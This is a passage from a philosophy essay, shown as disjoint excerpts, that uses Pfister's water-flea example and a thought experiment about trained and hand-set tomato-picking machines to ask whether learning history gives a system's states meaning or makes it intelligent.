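Pfister's main example is the water flea *Daphnia*, whose eye detects just four wavelengths of light. The flea swims towards green light, which usually comes with food, and away from ultraviolet light, which can damage it. Green light therefore means food to the flea, even though it knows nothing about light. If its nerves stopped passing on the signal, the same representation would still occur, but it would no longer do anything for the flea. Pfister thinks that a program that learns by reward could come to use green light in the same way, and that explaining this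 requires neither consciousness nor intentionality. He asks what Searle's intentionality would add to the explanation.

This account can explain some mistakes. If a flea swims towards a green lamp, its signal correctly represents green light but doesn't lead it to food. In effect, Pfister has separated what a state depends on from what it is for. Many philosophers would say the second is intentionality, so he may have explained intentionality rather than done without it.

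S has the same function in both pickers, and on Pfister's account it has the same meaning. But he also says that an artificial agent's goals come from its creators. If the greenhouses close and a film studio buys both machines to collect red plastic balls, S then means *ball* relative to the studio's goal, and reaching for a ball is a success. Dennett's drinks machine in Panama is a very similar case.

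A teleosemanticist would treat the two pickers differently. In the trained picker, S still means *ripe tomato* on the first day at the studio, so the machine keeps making mistakes even though its new owners are very happy with it. In the hand-set picker, there is a good case that the meaning changed with the owners. This is a real disagreement about what counts as an error, but it doesn't help anyone predict what either machine will do next, and a technician who wanted to improve the machines would only need to know what the studio wants.

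### When the greenhouse changes

The pickers would still behave alike if their surroundings changed in the same way. Suppose they are back in their greenhouses, and new lamps make unripe tomatoes look red. Both machines start to pick unripe fruit. If their learning mechanisms are on, failed sugar tests weaken the link between S and the arm at the same rate in both. If the mechanisms are off, both keep picking unripe fruit. Two machines in the same state and the same surroundings will behave the same way, apart from chance, whatever happened to them before.

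The defender can reply that real machines with different histories almost never have the same wiring. After a season of fog, wasps and split fruit, a trained machine will probably have connections that no engineer would have thought of. A buyer who can't inspect the wiring should therefore ask how the machine got it, and the same applies to language models, whose wiring nobody fully understands. But here history is only evidence about the wiring. If the buyer could examine every connection and work out its effects, knowing the history wouldn't improve their predictions.

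It would still explain why the wiring suits tomatoes. If ripe tomatoes were blue, the trained picker would have ended up reaching for blue ones even if nobody had noticed their colour. The hand-set picker would do so only if its engineer had noticed. So the trained picker found out the colour of ripe tomatoes itself, while the hand-set picker relied on its engineer to find it out. Block credited his machine's puns to its programmers for a similar reason.

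However, getting credit for a skill is different from having it. A lamp can cause the same burn as the sun, and the two burns hurt equally and need the same treatment, but only the one from the sun is called sunburn. If "intelligent" is a word like "sunburned", the hand-set picker could lack intelligence just because of its past, and so could a machine that can do anything a person can. People can use the word that way, but they would then need another word for what the capable machine has, and that word would cover most of what employers, teachers and AI researchers want to know about.

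A system's history can also matter to its intelligence without giving its states content. Largo would judge intelligence by how well a system behaves, how complex its mechanism is and the conditions under which it learned. By these criteria, *Rethinking intelligence* rates language models below people in some respects, partly because the models need far more examples than children do. A season of learning could therefore count in the trained picker's favour even if S had no content.

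The defender's best argument is about tasks that are new to everyone. An engineer can build in only what somebody already knows. A *general* intelligence must also handle tasks that nobody knows how to do, so it must be able to connect its own states to the world by finding things out. That seems right, and it fits Pfister's definition of intelligence as the ability to create new skills. But the argument requires only that a system be able to acquire states with original content, not that it already have them, and the hand-set picker has had that ability since it was built.

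By the end of its first season, the hand-set picker may have original content too. McNamara's point about pre-loaded states applies to it, because the sugar tests will have helped to keep S connected to the arm, even if no connection has changed. Its owner wouldn't notice any difference in the picking. A defender can accept this and say that learning systems normally acquire original content as they learn, but then their ability to learn makes them intelligent, rather than the content's origin.
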